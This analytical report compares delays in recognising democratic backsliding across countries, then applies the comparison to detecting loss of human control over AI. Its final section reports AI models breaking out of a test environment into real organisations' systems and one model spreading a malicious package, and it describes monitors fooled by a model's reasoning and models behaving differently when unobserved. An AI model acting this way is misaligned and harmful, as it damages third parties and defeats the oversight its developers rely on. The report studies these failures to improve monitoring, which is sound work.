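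Some evidence also counts against the label. Four federal judges ruled against the orders targeting law firms, and about seven million people joined protests on a single day in October 2025. Weyland argued in *Democracy's Resilience to Populism's Threat* (2024) that populist leaders destroy democracy only where institutions are weak and a crisis or windfall gives them overwhelming support. He thought American institutions were too strong for that. But he wrote before the second term, and Congress has since proved a weaker check than his argument suggests.

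The two sides agree on most of these events but define democracy differently. Levitsky's test is whether people suffer for opposing the government, while V-Dem separates democracies from autocracies by their elections and the freedoms around them. By V-Dem's standard, the country was still a democracy in 2025. Someone can accept that and still conclude that the government's opponents had begun to face consequences that are not normal in a liberal democracy.

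### Whether recognition was faster in the American case

In March 2026, 1 year and 2 months after Trump returned to office, V-Dem published its verdict that the United States was no longer a liberal democracy. Its verdicts on India and Hungary came later in their leaders' tenures, 6 years and 10 months after Modi took office and 9 years and 10 months after Orbán returned to office. But those verdicts were more severe, finding that the countries were no longer democracies at all.

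The lag was shorter mainly because the decline was faster. According to Nord and colleagues, a fall of this size took Orbán more than four years, Serbia's Aleksandar Vučić eight, and Modi and Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan about ten. The evidence was also unusually easy to find. One project recorded 2,651 of the administration's actions and statements that it considered authoritarian, and another listed more than 600 lawsuits. Experts had also watched Hungary for fifteen years and knew what to look for, which may have made them quicker to recognise a real decline or to see one in ambiguous events.

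The lag is much longer with an earlier starting date. The American LDI has been below 0.80 since 2017, Trump's first year in office. If the count starts in January 2017, the United States lost its liberal-democracy status after 9 years and 2 months. The trend verdict came much sooner. By March 2020, Lührmann and colleagues were describing the United States as the only country in Western Europe and North America with substantial autocratization.

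That earlier verdict is also a reason for caution about the latest score. In 2020, V-Dem gave the United States an LDI of 0.70 for 2019, but its current data give 0.74 for the same year. The score would have fallen if experts had simply become harsher with hindsight. A similar upward revision for 2025 would leave most of the decline in place, but it might be enough to reclassify the country as a liberal democracy for that year.

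If the president's party loses the midterm elections of November 2026, the result should be judged by the same standard as Orbán's defeat in Hungary. It would show that the opposition could win, but not how fair the contest was. Anyone who thinks it would settle the American dispute should also think that Orbán's defeat settled the Hungarian one. If an autocracy can lose an election, such a result is not enough to dismiss Levitsky's label. V-Dem's experts will judge how fair the midterms were when they rate American elections for the first time since 2024.

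## Ways to detect decline earlier and the false alarms they cause

V-Dem will publish its ratings of the 2026 midterms about four months after the vote, and a country in slow decline can take years to appear on its list of autocratizing countries. Some faster methods lower the threshold for a warning, and others record events or opinions within weeks. They gain speed by relying on weaker evidence, so they also raise more false alarms.

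### How V-Dem's Watchlist did in its first year

V-Dem (2025) introduced a Watchlist of countries whose Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) has fallen by at least 0.075. Its cautious rule for counting a country as autocratizing requires a fall of 0.10. V-Dem calls countries with a fall of at least 0.05 but less than 0.075 "near misses" and treats anything smaller as noise. A country whose EDI falls by 0.03 a year becomes a near miss with the second year's data, joins the Watchlist with the third and counts as autocratizing with the fourth.

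The first Watchlist named Cyprus, Madagascar, Namibia, Russia, Slovakia, Slovenia and Togo. A year later, Nord and colleagues identified ten new autocratizers, four of them from that list.

| Position in March 2025 | Countries | New autocratizers in March 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchlist | 7 | 4 (Madagascar, Slovakia, Slovenia, Togo) | 57% |
| Other near misses | 13 | 2 (Croatia, Italy) | 15% |
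| Neither | 114 | 4 (Cambodia, Kuwait, United Kingdom, United States) | 4% |

The table leaves out the 45 countries that V-Dem already listed as autocratizing. Being on the Watchlist clearly had predictive value, but the test was easy because countries such as Slovenia, which was only 0.004 short, were already close to the threshold. V-Dem also used the same kind of expert ratings for the warning and the outcome, so the result shows that the ratings kept falling but doesn't show whether they were accurate.

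Cyprus, Namibia and Russia did not qualify and are still on the Watchlist, but it is too early to call them false alarms. V-Dem describes democracy in Cyprus as eroding slowly for nearly a decade, so Cyprus may still qualify later. Namibia is the most doubtful case, because V-Dem mainly blamed a former president, who died in 2024, and his information minister.

The four countries that V-Dem missed show the limits of a lower threshold. The American EDI fell by 0.10 in 2025 alone, so the United States went from outside the near misses to the main list in one edition. Kuwait's EDI also fell very sharply that year. Cambodia dropped off the main list in 2025 and returned a year later. The United Kingdom had fallen less than halfway to the threshold by 2024, according to the data available at the time. Either it lost at least 0.05 in 2025 or V-Dem has since revised its estimates for earlier years.

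In 2025, V-Dem's researchers used their own judgement, not the Watchlist, to warn about the United States, a year before their rule did. Their data ended in December 2024, so they used other sources to describe President Trump's first six weeks back in office and asked whether a democratic breakdown was "in the making".

The 2026 Watchlist has eight countries: Bulgaria, Cyprus, Namibia, Portugal, Russia, Sierra Leone, Sudan and Vanuatu. If the first year's rate holds, four or five of them will qualify for the main list in March 2027. Sierra Leone and Sudan were on the main list a year earlier and fell just below the threshold, so moving between the two lists can mean very little.

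### Recording events instead of scores

The Democratic Erosion Event Dataset (DEED) lists individual acts, such as the closure of a newspaper or a court ruling against the government. Its coders sort them into precursors of erosion, symptoms of erosion, resistance to it, and events that destabilise autocracies. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *DEED v7 Dataset Release* (2025) describes 23,421 events in 156 countries.

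This event dataset is slow to update. The version released in December 2025 stops in 2023. Its sources are students' case studies and Freedom House's annual reports, so it probably misses anything that Freedom House overlooked unless a student noticed it.

The counts are also hard to interpret. Version 6 had only 5,979 events, and most of the increase since then came from coding more reports. Baron and colleagues point out that the dataset does not weight events by severity, so a successful coup and a crackdown on one protest each count once. Precursors include polarisation and media bias, which are common in democracies that never break down, so an alarm based on them would go off constantly.

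DEED is more useful for checking a disputed score. In Türkiye, V-Dem's score fell sharply after 2012 while Little and Meng's index of objective indicators barely moved. DEED shows a surge of events in 2013, when the government violently repressed protests, and another in 2016, when it made widespread arrests after a failed coup. Baron and colleagues conclude that the objective index missed a real decline. But they think V-Dem's experts probably overreacted in Brazil, where V-Dem's score fell from 2016 while the objective index rose. Many of the events DEED recorded for 2018 concerned Jair Bolsonaro's candidacy and anti-democratic rhetoric, little of which became policy. Baron and colleagues' view of Brazil is plausible, but it depends on whether threats count as erosion, and Corrales and Stokes include Brazil among their cases of erosion.

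International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation based in Stockholm, runs a faster event record. Its *Democracy Tracker Methodology and User Guide* (2026) describes monthly reports on 173 countries, starting in August 2022. Each report summarises an event, names the aspects of democracy it affects and rates its impact on a five-point scale from exceptionally negative to exceptionally positive. At least five people verify each report before publication, according to the guide's 2023 edition.

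A tracker like this could record a law on a constitutional court within weeks, along with what analysts thought of it before they knew how the government would use it. But rating events one at a time makes it easy to miss a pattern like the one in Hungary's early reforms. There seems to be no published test of whether the tracker's ratings predict later downgrades by the annual indices.

### Asking experts more often, and asking for forecasts

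Bright Line Watch polls American political scientists about three times a year. Its report *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) gives their average ratings of American democracy, out of 100.

| Survey | Average expert rating |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 67 |
| February 2025 | 55 |
| April 2025 | 53 |
| September 2025 | 54 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 58 |
| February–March 2026 | 57 |
| July 2026 | 60 |

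The rating fell by 12 points about a year before V-Dem published its verdict. No other method discussed here gave such a clear early signal. But the survey would be difficult to copy in most countries, because it had 568 respondents in July, while V-Dem sometimes struggles to find five experts for a question.

The experts were worse at predicting what came next. Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025) reported that in September 2025 they expected further decline by 2027. Their ratings rose in the next survey. The first responses averaged 60, above earlier forecasts, according to Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency*. The forecast for 2027 could still prove correct, but Bright Line Watch now adjusts some of the experts' predictions for their "record of excess pessimism".

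The rebound may mean that experts overreacted in early 2025, or that courts, voters and the opposition have limited the damage since. Either way, the July rating was still 7 points below the one before Trump returned, so the February alarm correctly indicated the direction of change.

Repeated surveys also record what people thought at the time, before hindsight changed their views. In July 2026, Democrats among the general public rated American democracy in 2017 at 63, up from the 56 Democrats gave it that year. They rated 2024 at 52, down from 62 at the time.

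Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus use a list of 37 events that could erode American democracy in 2025 and 2026. Eleven of them had occurred by July 2026. The forecasters also predict Bright Line Watch's ratings. Human forecasters expected a rating of 51 at the end of 2026, which would be a record low, while two AI forecasting systems, Mantic and FutureSearch, each expected 56. This five-point gap shows how uncertain even a short-term forecast is.

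Statistical forecasts estimate a country's chance of breakdown from the features of countries where democracy broke down before. They could cover the whole world cheaply, but they have few relevant cases to learn from. Somer and McCoy's *Alarm or Caution?* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, counts only 25 countries with gradual backsliding since 1990, fewer than one a year. Adding earlier breakdowns would give a model more data, but many of those were coups, which happen differently. A model that uses V-Dem's scores as inputs would also inherit any delay in those scores.

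### Why most alarms about a rare event are false

Suppose that 4 of 100 democracies begin to decline in a given year, and that a detection method catches 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 96. It would produce about 3 true alarms and 10 false ones, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct. These numbers are invented, and a real method might well do worse.

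| Method (invented figures) | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 3.2 | 9.6 | 25% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 10% | 4.0 | 9.6 | 29% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 2% | 3.2 | 1.9 | 63% |
| Two independent methods like the first, counting only countries both flag | 2.6 | 1.0 | 73% |

Wrongly flagging fewer stable countries makes an alarm much more trustworthy, while catching every decline hardly does, because stable countries far outnumber declining ones and produce most of the false alarms. V-Dem's near misses had a record similar to the first method's, with 6 of 20 qualifying within a year.

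Requiring two methods to agree looks best in the table, but it misses more declines, and real methods are not independent. DEED's coders read Freedom House's reports, and experts in different surveys follow the same news. If a misleading story affects both methods, their agreement adds little evidence of a decline.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. Let *p* be the chance that it is true, *B* the harm that a response would prevent if it is true, and *C* the cost of responding if it is false. Responding makes sense when

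*p × B > (1 − p) × C*

If *p* is 25 per cent, a response has to prevent more than three times as much harm as it would do if the alarm were false. Sending election observers or asking a government to explain a new law would easily meet that condition, but suspending funds or calling a general strike might not.

### What alarm and caution cost

People who want to defend democracy often disagree about whether it is in danger. Somer and McCoy call this "regime uncertainty" and divide these people into three groups. *Alarmists* see an imminent threat and favour extraordinary measures, including ones outside the normal institutions. *Cautioners* see some violations but want to stick to ordinary opposition until the evidence is stronger. *Strategic alarmists* see the same threat as alarmists but prefer ordinary politics where possible, partly because they doubt the public would support anything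 more drastic.

Türkiye's 2010 constitutional referendum shows the downside of caution. The government put 26 amendments to a single vote. Most expanded rights, but several made it possible to pack the courts with loyalists. Many voters who wanted the reforms supported the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes", while opponents saw it as part of a longer pattern of partisan appointments and polarising rhetoric. The faster methods would not have settled the disagreement, since DEED has very few events for Türkiye before 2013.

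Warnings about unfair elections can help the government win, because people who believe that elections no longer matter may stay at home. After Venezuela's opposition denounced the 2004 recall vote as fraudulent, it struggled to persuade its own supporters to vote in local elections later that year. Somer and McCoy contrast this with the Turkish opposition, whose politicians avoid complaining in public about unfair elections and insist that they can win. This may have slowed the decline in Türkiye, but it hasn't stopped it.

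Opposition politicians also have an interest in raising the alarm, because they want to replace the government. Voters who doubt their motives may ignore a correct warning. An index producer has less to gain, but it too can lose credibility if too many of its warnings prove false.

Opposition politicians find it easier to agree on a response to backsliding if they wait. In March 2025, American Democrats split over whether to force a government shutdown, and their Senate leader helped Republicans avoid one. In January 2026, after immigration officers had killed two citizens in Minneapolis, the party united behind the threat of a partial shutdown. Venezuela's opposition parties united to win the 2015 legislative election only after a decade and a half of backsliding.

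It is harder to establish whether earlier action would have worked better. Nord and colleagues report that about 70 per cent of autocratization episodes in the current wave have ended in a reversal, mostly around the end of the first electoral cycle. They list acting early as one of three important factors, along with strong institutions and an active society. But mild declines may be easier to reverse, in which case they would reverse early whether or not anyone had warned about them.

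Somer and McCoy's figures look much worse. Only 4 of their 25 countries regained their original level of democracy, and only Sri Lanka has kept it for more than five years. But they count only declines that lasted at least five years, which leaves out any that people stopped sooner. Their figures therefore show how hard recovery is after a long decline, but not how often early resistance succeeds.

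### Probabilities, more frequent reports and advance lists

An index producer could publish the probability of a decline instead of waiting until it is ready to declare one. V-Dem's simulated values already give the chance that a score has really fallen. A government might ask a few questions at 30 per cent and reconsider its aid at 80. The producer would need to state whether it means the chance that a score has already fallen or the chance that it will keep falling. It would also need to publish its record, so that readers could check whether roughly three in ten of the countries given a 30 per cent chance of decline went on to decline.

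In Bright Line Watch's July survey, 55 per cent of experts asked about the present chose free elections with moderate checks on power, and 41 per cent chose unfair elections with weak checks. A headline giving only the larger group's answer would be accurate, but it would leave out that two in five experts disagreed.

More frequent reports would help most with fast declines. A quarterly index might have recorded much of the American decline in the spring of 2025. It would have detected Hungary's slow decline a few months earlier at most. More frequent reports also create more chances for error. If a monthly method wrongly flags 2 per cent of stable countries each month, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 21 of 96 stable countries at least once in a year.

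Deciding in advance which acts will count as backsliding makes it harder for experts to change their standards later, or for parties to excuse their own side. The list should be agreed before anyone knows who will be in power. Somer and McCoy think that agreeing on the threat may matter even more than assessing it correctly. That is true for organising a coalition, but a shared mistake can do harm, as the Turkish referendum suggests.

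The list of 37 events on Metaculus is useful because people can check whether each one happened, but a count of 11 could mean serious damage or a series of minor abuses. A government can also read the list and choose a method that isn't on it. An alarm triggered by any enlargement of a constitutional court would have caught Hungary early, but it would also flag ordinary reforms.

Such a trigger is therefore better used to start a review than to declare that a country is in decline. In the invented example, lawyers and country specialists would have to examine only the 13 flagged countries instead of all 100. If they confirmed 90 per cent of the true alarms and dismissed 80 per cent of the false ones, about five countries would remain, three of them in real decline. The Venice Commission did this kind of review in Hungary in 2011 and 2013, years before the indices reclassified the country's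 regime. Reviewers can improve on the first alarm only if they look at new evidence, such as the text of a law and the powers of people appointed under it, instead of the news stories that prompted the alarm.

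## What such delays would mean for noticing a loss of human control over AI

Human control over AI is people's practical ability to make the decisions that matter to them and to direct, correct and stop AI systems. Some researchers think people could lose it much as Hungary lost fair elections, through many small steps that each look acceptable. No yearly index seems to exist that would record such a loss. The nearest substitutes are figures that AI companies publish about themselves, a few outside reviews, and the record of incidents in 2026 in which AI models broke into real organisations' computers. The incidents that the AI company Anthropic has dated took months to notice and then days or weeks to make public.

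### How people could lose control gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states mostly serve people because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI systems can do the same work better or more cheaply, firms will hand them tasks and then decisions, because firms that insist on close human oversight will fall behind. A government funded by taxes on AI profits will have little reason to represent its citizens. Companies that gain from the change can use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which makes it harder to correct the economy through politics. None of this requires a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI system that seeks power.

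People might not notice that they were losing control over AI, because they could stay well off while their share of economic decisions shrank. GDP would grow and the usual statistics would look healthy. Venezuela's oil boom similarly made its democratic decline hard to judge.

In Hungary, lawyers recognised the danger early by reading new laws and asking whom they protected. That method works less well for AI, because a firm that lets an AI system choose its suppliers isn't trying to entrench anyone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes loss of control as building up through local decisions to delegate, many of them rational. There may be no one behind it whose intentions an observer could infer.

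Humans could also lose control through persuasion. An AI system that advises managers, officials or voters might change what they want, and they would then defend its role. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) connects this risk to three classic accounts of power. For Robert Dahl, A has power over B if A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added the power to keep options off the table. Steven Lukes added the shaping of people's wants, which is hard to detect because the people affected report no grievance. The paper models the first two and leaves Lukes's for later work, although surveys would be most likely to miss that kind, since citizens who had lost influence this way would say they were satisfied.

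*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a related failure described by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In this scenario, training rewards patterns of behaviour that happen to gain influence, and every measured objective looks fine until the AI systems have taken control of their own oversight. The paper adds that this could happen without competition between systems or a harmful goal, because a single AI system meant to promote people's welfare could find it rational to weaken their ability to overrule it.

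These scenarios are hypothetical, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The definition of loss also matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves "permanent disempowerment" for cases in which people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back, so temporary delegation does not qualify. By that standard, Hungary's loss was not permanent, since voters removed Orbán in 2026, six years after V-Dem had called the country an autocracy. A verdict that comes ten years late does less harm if people can still reverse the decline.

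### What researchers propose to count

Kulveit and colleagues call for research to estimate the degree of disempowerment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises their priorities as distinguishing AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, finding the tipping points, and measuring which remedies work. The same paper suggests tracking indicators over time, but warns that subtle losses might go undetected until people have already ceded authority.

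The most developed list of measures covers only AI research and development. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that the research process needs and the oversight it gets:

*oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved*

The gap can grow even if people check as much as before, because AI systems produce more code and experiments that need checking. It can also shrink, for instance if AI systems make fewer errors than people or help review the work.

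Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures. Six of them, including test scores on research tasks and the share of research spending that goes to computing, mainly track how far automation has gone or how fast AI is improving. The other eight are more informative about human control over AI.

| Measure | What it would count | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight tests | Share of staged sabotage attempts that a company's checks catch | Falls |
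| Misalignment tests | How often models cheat, sabotage work or fake good behaviour | Rises |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choosing research priorities, training runs and releases, as staff report it | Rises |
| Researchers' time | Hours that people spend overseeing AI's work | Falls |
| Later checks of AI's work | Share of AI-written code and analysis with defects, by level of review | Rises |
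| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of AI systems' attempts to subvert real research | Rises |
| Headcount | Number and seniority of human researchers | Falls |
| Permission lists | Actions that AI systems may take without human approval | Grows longer |

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the measures together. If AI systems take part in more high-stakes decisions and reviewers also find more defects in their work, that is much more concerning than either change alone. A permission list is probably the closest equivalent to the legal changes that Hungarian lawyers read, since it records a transfer of authority on the day it takes effect. It would not show whether an employee approves every action without reading it.

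*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies patterns of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots and distinguishes them from mere deference to the chatbot. It links these patterns to a wider loss of human control through competition. If teams of people and AI systems outperform people working alone but express different values in their work, important work could drift away from what people want. Labour's share of GDP, which statistical offices already publish, would be another useful indicator, but it could also fall because owners of capital had gained at workers' expense while people still made the decisions.

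### What companies and evaluators measure now

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated in a September 2026 post that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. Anthropic also compared Claude's choice of the next research step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's success rate rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

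Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Repeating the analysis every few months with the same definitions could show whether decisions about what to do were also passing to AI.

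All of these figures show who does the work, not who could stop it. Staff may have firm control of a laboratory where AI leads a quarter of the research if they understand the results and can halt the projects, but they may not have it where AI leads 5 per cent if nobody checks that work.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, provides much of the outside evidence. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covered the period to 15 July and came out on 14 August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just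 below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both descriptions were true, and the difference mattered only because 2 was a meaningful cutoff. The same problem arose with Hungary's religious-freedom score in 2019, when a single point separated Free from Partly Free.

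METR also made its own estimate, using internal data that Anthropic supplied from 12 August to 29 October (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

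Two of METR's reviews took longer to appear than V-Dem's scores usually do. The delays below run from the end of the period described or from the end of METR's access to data.

| Publication | Data end | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR: risks at four companies | 16 March 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 64 days |
| Anthropic: risk report | 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 30 days |
| METR: review of that report on automated research | 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 113 days |
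| METR: its own estimate of acceleration | 29 October 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 7 days |

The last row shows that an outside evaluator can publish within a week if it has access to current data.

### How long the 2026 break-ins went unnoticed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found in 141,006 test runs. Claude models had been looking for a hidden piece of information in what they had been told was a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had given them real internet access, and they broke into the systems of three organisations.

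In August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs that its first search had missed. These runs included an incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

| Incident | Happened | Found | Disclosed | Time to find | Time to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January 2026 | August 2026 | September 2026 | About 7 months | Less than 6 weeks |
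| Earliest of the three incidents found in July | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | About 3 months | 6 days |

Anthropic already had the evidence in its own files, and looked for it only because another company had disclosed a similar case. The first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Almost all of the delay therefore came before anyone recognised the event, whereas in Hungary most of the delay came after the first lower rating.

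Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents also changed. On 30 July, it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as people intend. By September, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. In the worst case, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but when researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, it usually continued. Six weeks is a quick correction by the standards of democracy indices, but anyone who read only the first announcement would have been left with the milder interpretation.

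The UK AI Security Institute, an outside tester, reported a separate incident on 4 August in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Failures of human safeguards can go unreported for more than a year. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not cover some 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The public learned of this in August 2026, fifteen months after the gap opened (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

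### Which parts of the delay would shrink or grow

The reasoning below, including the invented example, is this report's own. It applies the three parts of recognition lag used for Hungary and Venezuela: the time from the start of backsliding to the first changed rating, from that rating to the threshold, and from the threshold to publication.

The wait for a first changed rating could be much shorter for the actions of individual AI systems, because those actions leave logs. Anthropic could reread a record of the January incident made as it happened, while a V-Dem expert who reconsiders 2012 has to rely on memory and on sources influenced by later events. But logs help only if someone searches them for the right thing, and they don't show when a ministry no longer has staff who could do a task without AI. For that kind of dependence, the wait could be longer than it was in Hungary, where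 each step at least appeared in the official gazette.

Whether the second part of the delay shrinks depends on what raters are looking for. It hardly exists for break-ins, since one unauthorised entry is enough for a verdict. It has no end point when control is lost gradually, because nobody has agreed on a threshold. Companies have set thresholds for some narrower questions, and fast change can make the wait short in those cases.

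Publication would probably take up a larger share of the total delay for AI than it did for Hungary. According to METR's analysis, Anthropic's progress sped up after October 2025. METR published this finding on 5 November 2026, about 370 days later. If the models of 15 July 2026 had already crossed the early warning threshold, at least 113 of those days, or 31 per cent, came after the crossing. The equivalent share for V-Dem's verdict on Hungary was under 3 per cent. This comparison concerns only how quickly outsiders learn about a change, since faster research is not itself a loss of human control.

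Secrecy can add to the delay, because companies use their strongest models internally before the public hears of them, and outsiders who track only released models see a slower trend. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding internal models raised one estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

### When the reporting interval matters more than the threshold

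V-Dem's data on countries where democracy declined slowly or quickly suggest how to design reports on AI. Suppose an index of human control over AI runs from 0 to 1 and starts to fall on 1 January, and each report comes out one month after the period it covers. The index falls by 0.03 a month in the fast case and by 0.03 a year in the slow case.

| Reports | Fall needed for a verdict | Fast case: verdict after | Lost by then | Slow case: verdict after | Lost by then |
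|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.10 | 13 months | 0.39 | 49 months | 0.12 |
| Yearly | 0.05 | 13 months | 0.39 | 25 months | 0.06 |
| Quarterly | 0.10 | 7 months | 0.21 | 43 months | 0.11 |
| Monthly | 0.10 | 5 months | 0.15 | 41 months | 0.10 |

Halving the threshold brings the verdict forward by two years in the slow case but doesn't change its timing in the fast case. Monthly reports bring the verdict forward by eight months in both cases, but those eight months make a difference of 0.24 in the fast case and only 0.02 in the slow one.

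Let *d* be the fall per month, *I* the number of months between reports and *T* the threshold. If a decline starts just after a report, a lower threshold stops helping once

*d × I ≥ T*

because the next report will then show a fall beyond the threshold however low it is. The American Electoral Democracy Index came close to this in 2025, when it fell by 0.10 in a single year.

Anthropic's figures suggest that some changes inside AI laboratories are already in the fast range. It published risk reports in February and August 2026, and its estimate of the share of research led by Claude rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent between those months. A reader with only the February and August figures would have been warned at the same time whether the threshold was 5 per cent or 25. For indicators that can change this much in half a year, more frequent reports seem worth the extra false alarms.

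### Why human control is harder to rate than democracy

V-Dem's experts disagree about weights and thresholds, but they answer the same questions about every country. No such questionnaire exists for human control over AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a number from 0, for no meaningful agency, to 1, for strong human influence, but only as shorthand. Anyone assigning that number would first have to decide which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count, and the number would not show how influence is distributed among people. Scholars of Venezuela argued over similar choices for a decade, even though they had elections and courts to examine. Humanity as a whole has no defined seat of authority and no explicit goals, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out.

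People who rate democracies can also compare a new case with dozens of earlier breakdowns, but nobody has yet seen a society lose control to AI, so no one can check which early signs are reliable.

Even the narrower tests are hard to keep comparable. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of all Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so those tests could no longer measure improvement. METR's estimate of acceleration depends partly on a composite of many tests, and Brinsa reports that the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how difficult the tasks are assumed to be. An expert panel's ratings would vary similarly if it changed its scale every few months.

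#### Developers rate themselves

AI companies provide most of the evidence about their own systems, whereas a serious democracy index would not let a government score itself. For a September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, along with background data on earlier models. METR ran a few of its own tests over ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the researchers did not change their conclusions.

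METR had far more access for its November assessment and controlled its own methods and conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That reason is partly commercial and partly a real safety concern, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the problem worse. Still, METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

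Self-rating has some value. Anthropic itself disclosed the break-ins and the missing filters, and it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. In May, an outside reviewer, METR (2026), found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. The Hungarian government never gave Freedom House the kind of access that Anthropic gave METR. But a company can decide what the evaluator sees and what the public reads.

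#### Raters learn about AI from AI

Anthropic's first search for break-ins used an AI agent, which missed the transcripts containing the January incident. Anthropic later regretted relying so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs in its July verdict. New monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident when Anthropic tested them, because they also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no one outside would see the answer.

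Chan and colleagues warn that misalignment tests can understate the problem because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The 26 per cent estimate also depends on AI judgement, as does part of the August risk report, which includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

Errors that raters share are the most dangerous kind for any panel. V-Dem's model can correct for one expert who is too lenient, but not for five experts who make the same mistake. If the raters of human control all relied on the same AI system to summarise the evidence, they would agree closely, and the published uncertainty would shrink even as the system's errors spread among them. Some raters should therefore work from raw logs and interviews, and others should use a different company's models.

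### Continuous monitoring and slow institutions

There are good reasons to expect shorter delays than in politics. Chan and colleagues point out that continuous monitoring is feasible for AI agents, whereas nobody could watch every official in Hungary all day. Live monitoring could cut a delay of months to seconds, since Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch behaviour like that in the break-ins.

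Monitoring at this scale requires a quick way to sort out false alarms. Anthropic's large scan first searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, less than 2 per cent. Those contained the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts because no human team could have read that many. This two-stage review makes the volume manageable, but it again relies on AI judgement.

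A monitor also checks only what an AI system does. It can stop a model from breaking into a database, but it cannot detect whether a company's managers still understand the work they approve. The gradual losses of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe would consist mostly of authorised actions.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI's abilities will keep improving quickly but argue that its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, society as a whole is closer to the slow case in the table, and a yearly survey with a low threshold would give useful warning.

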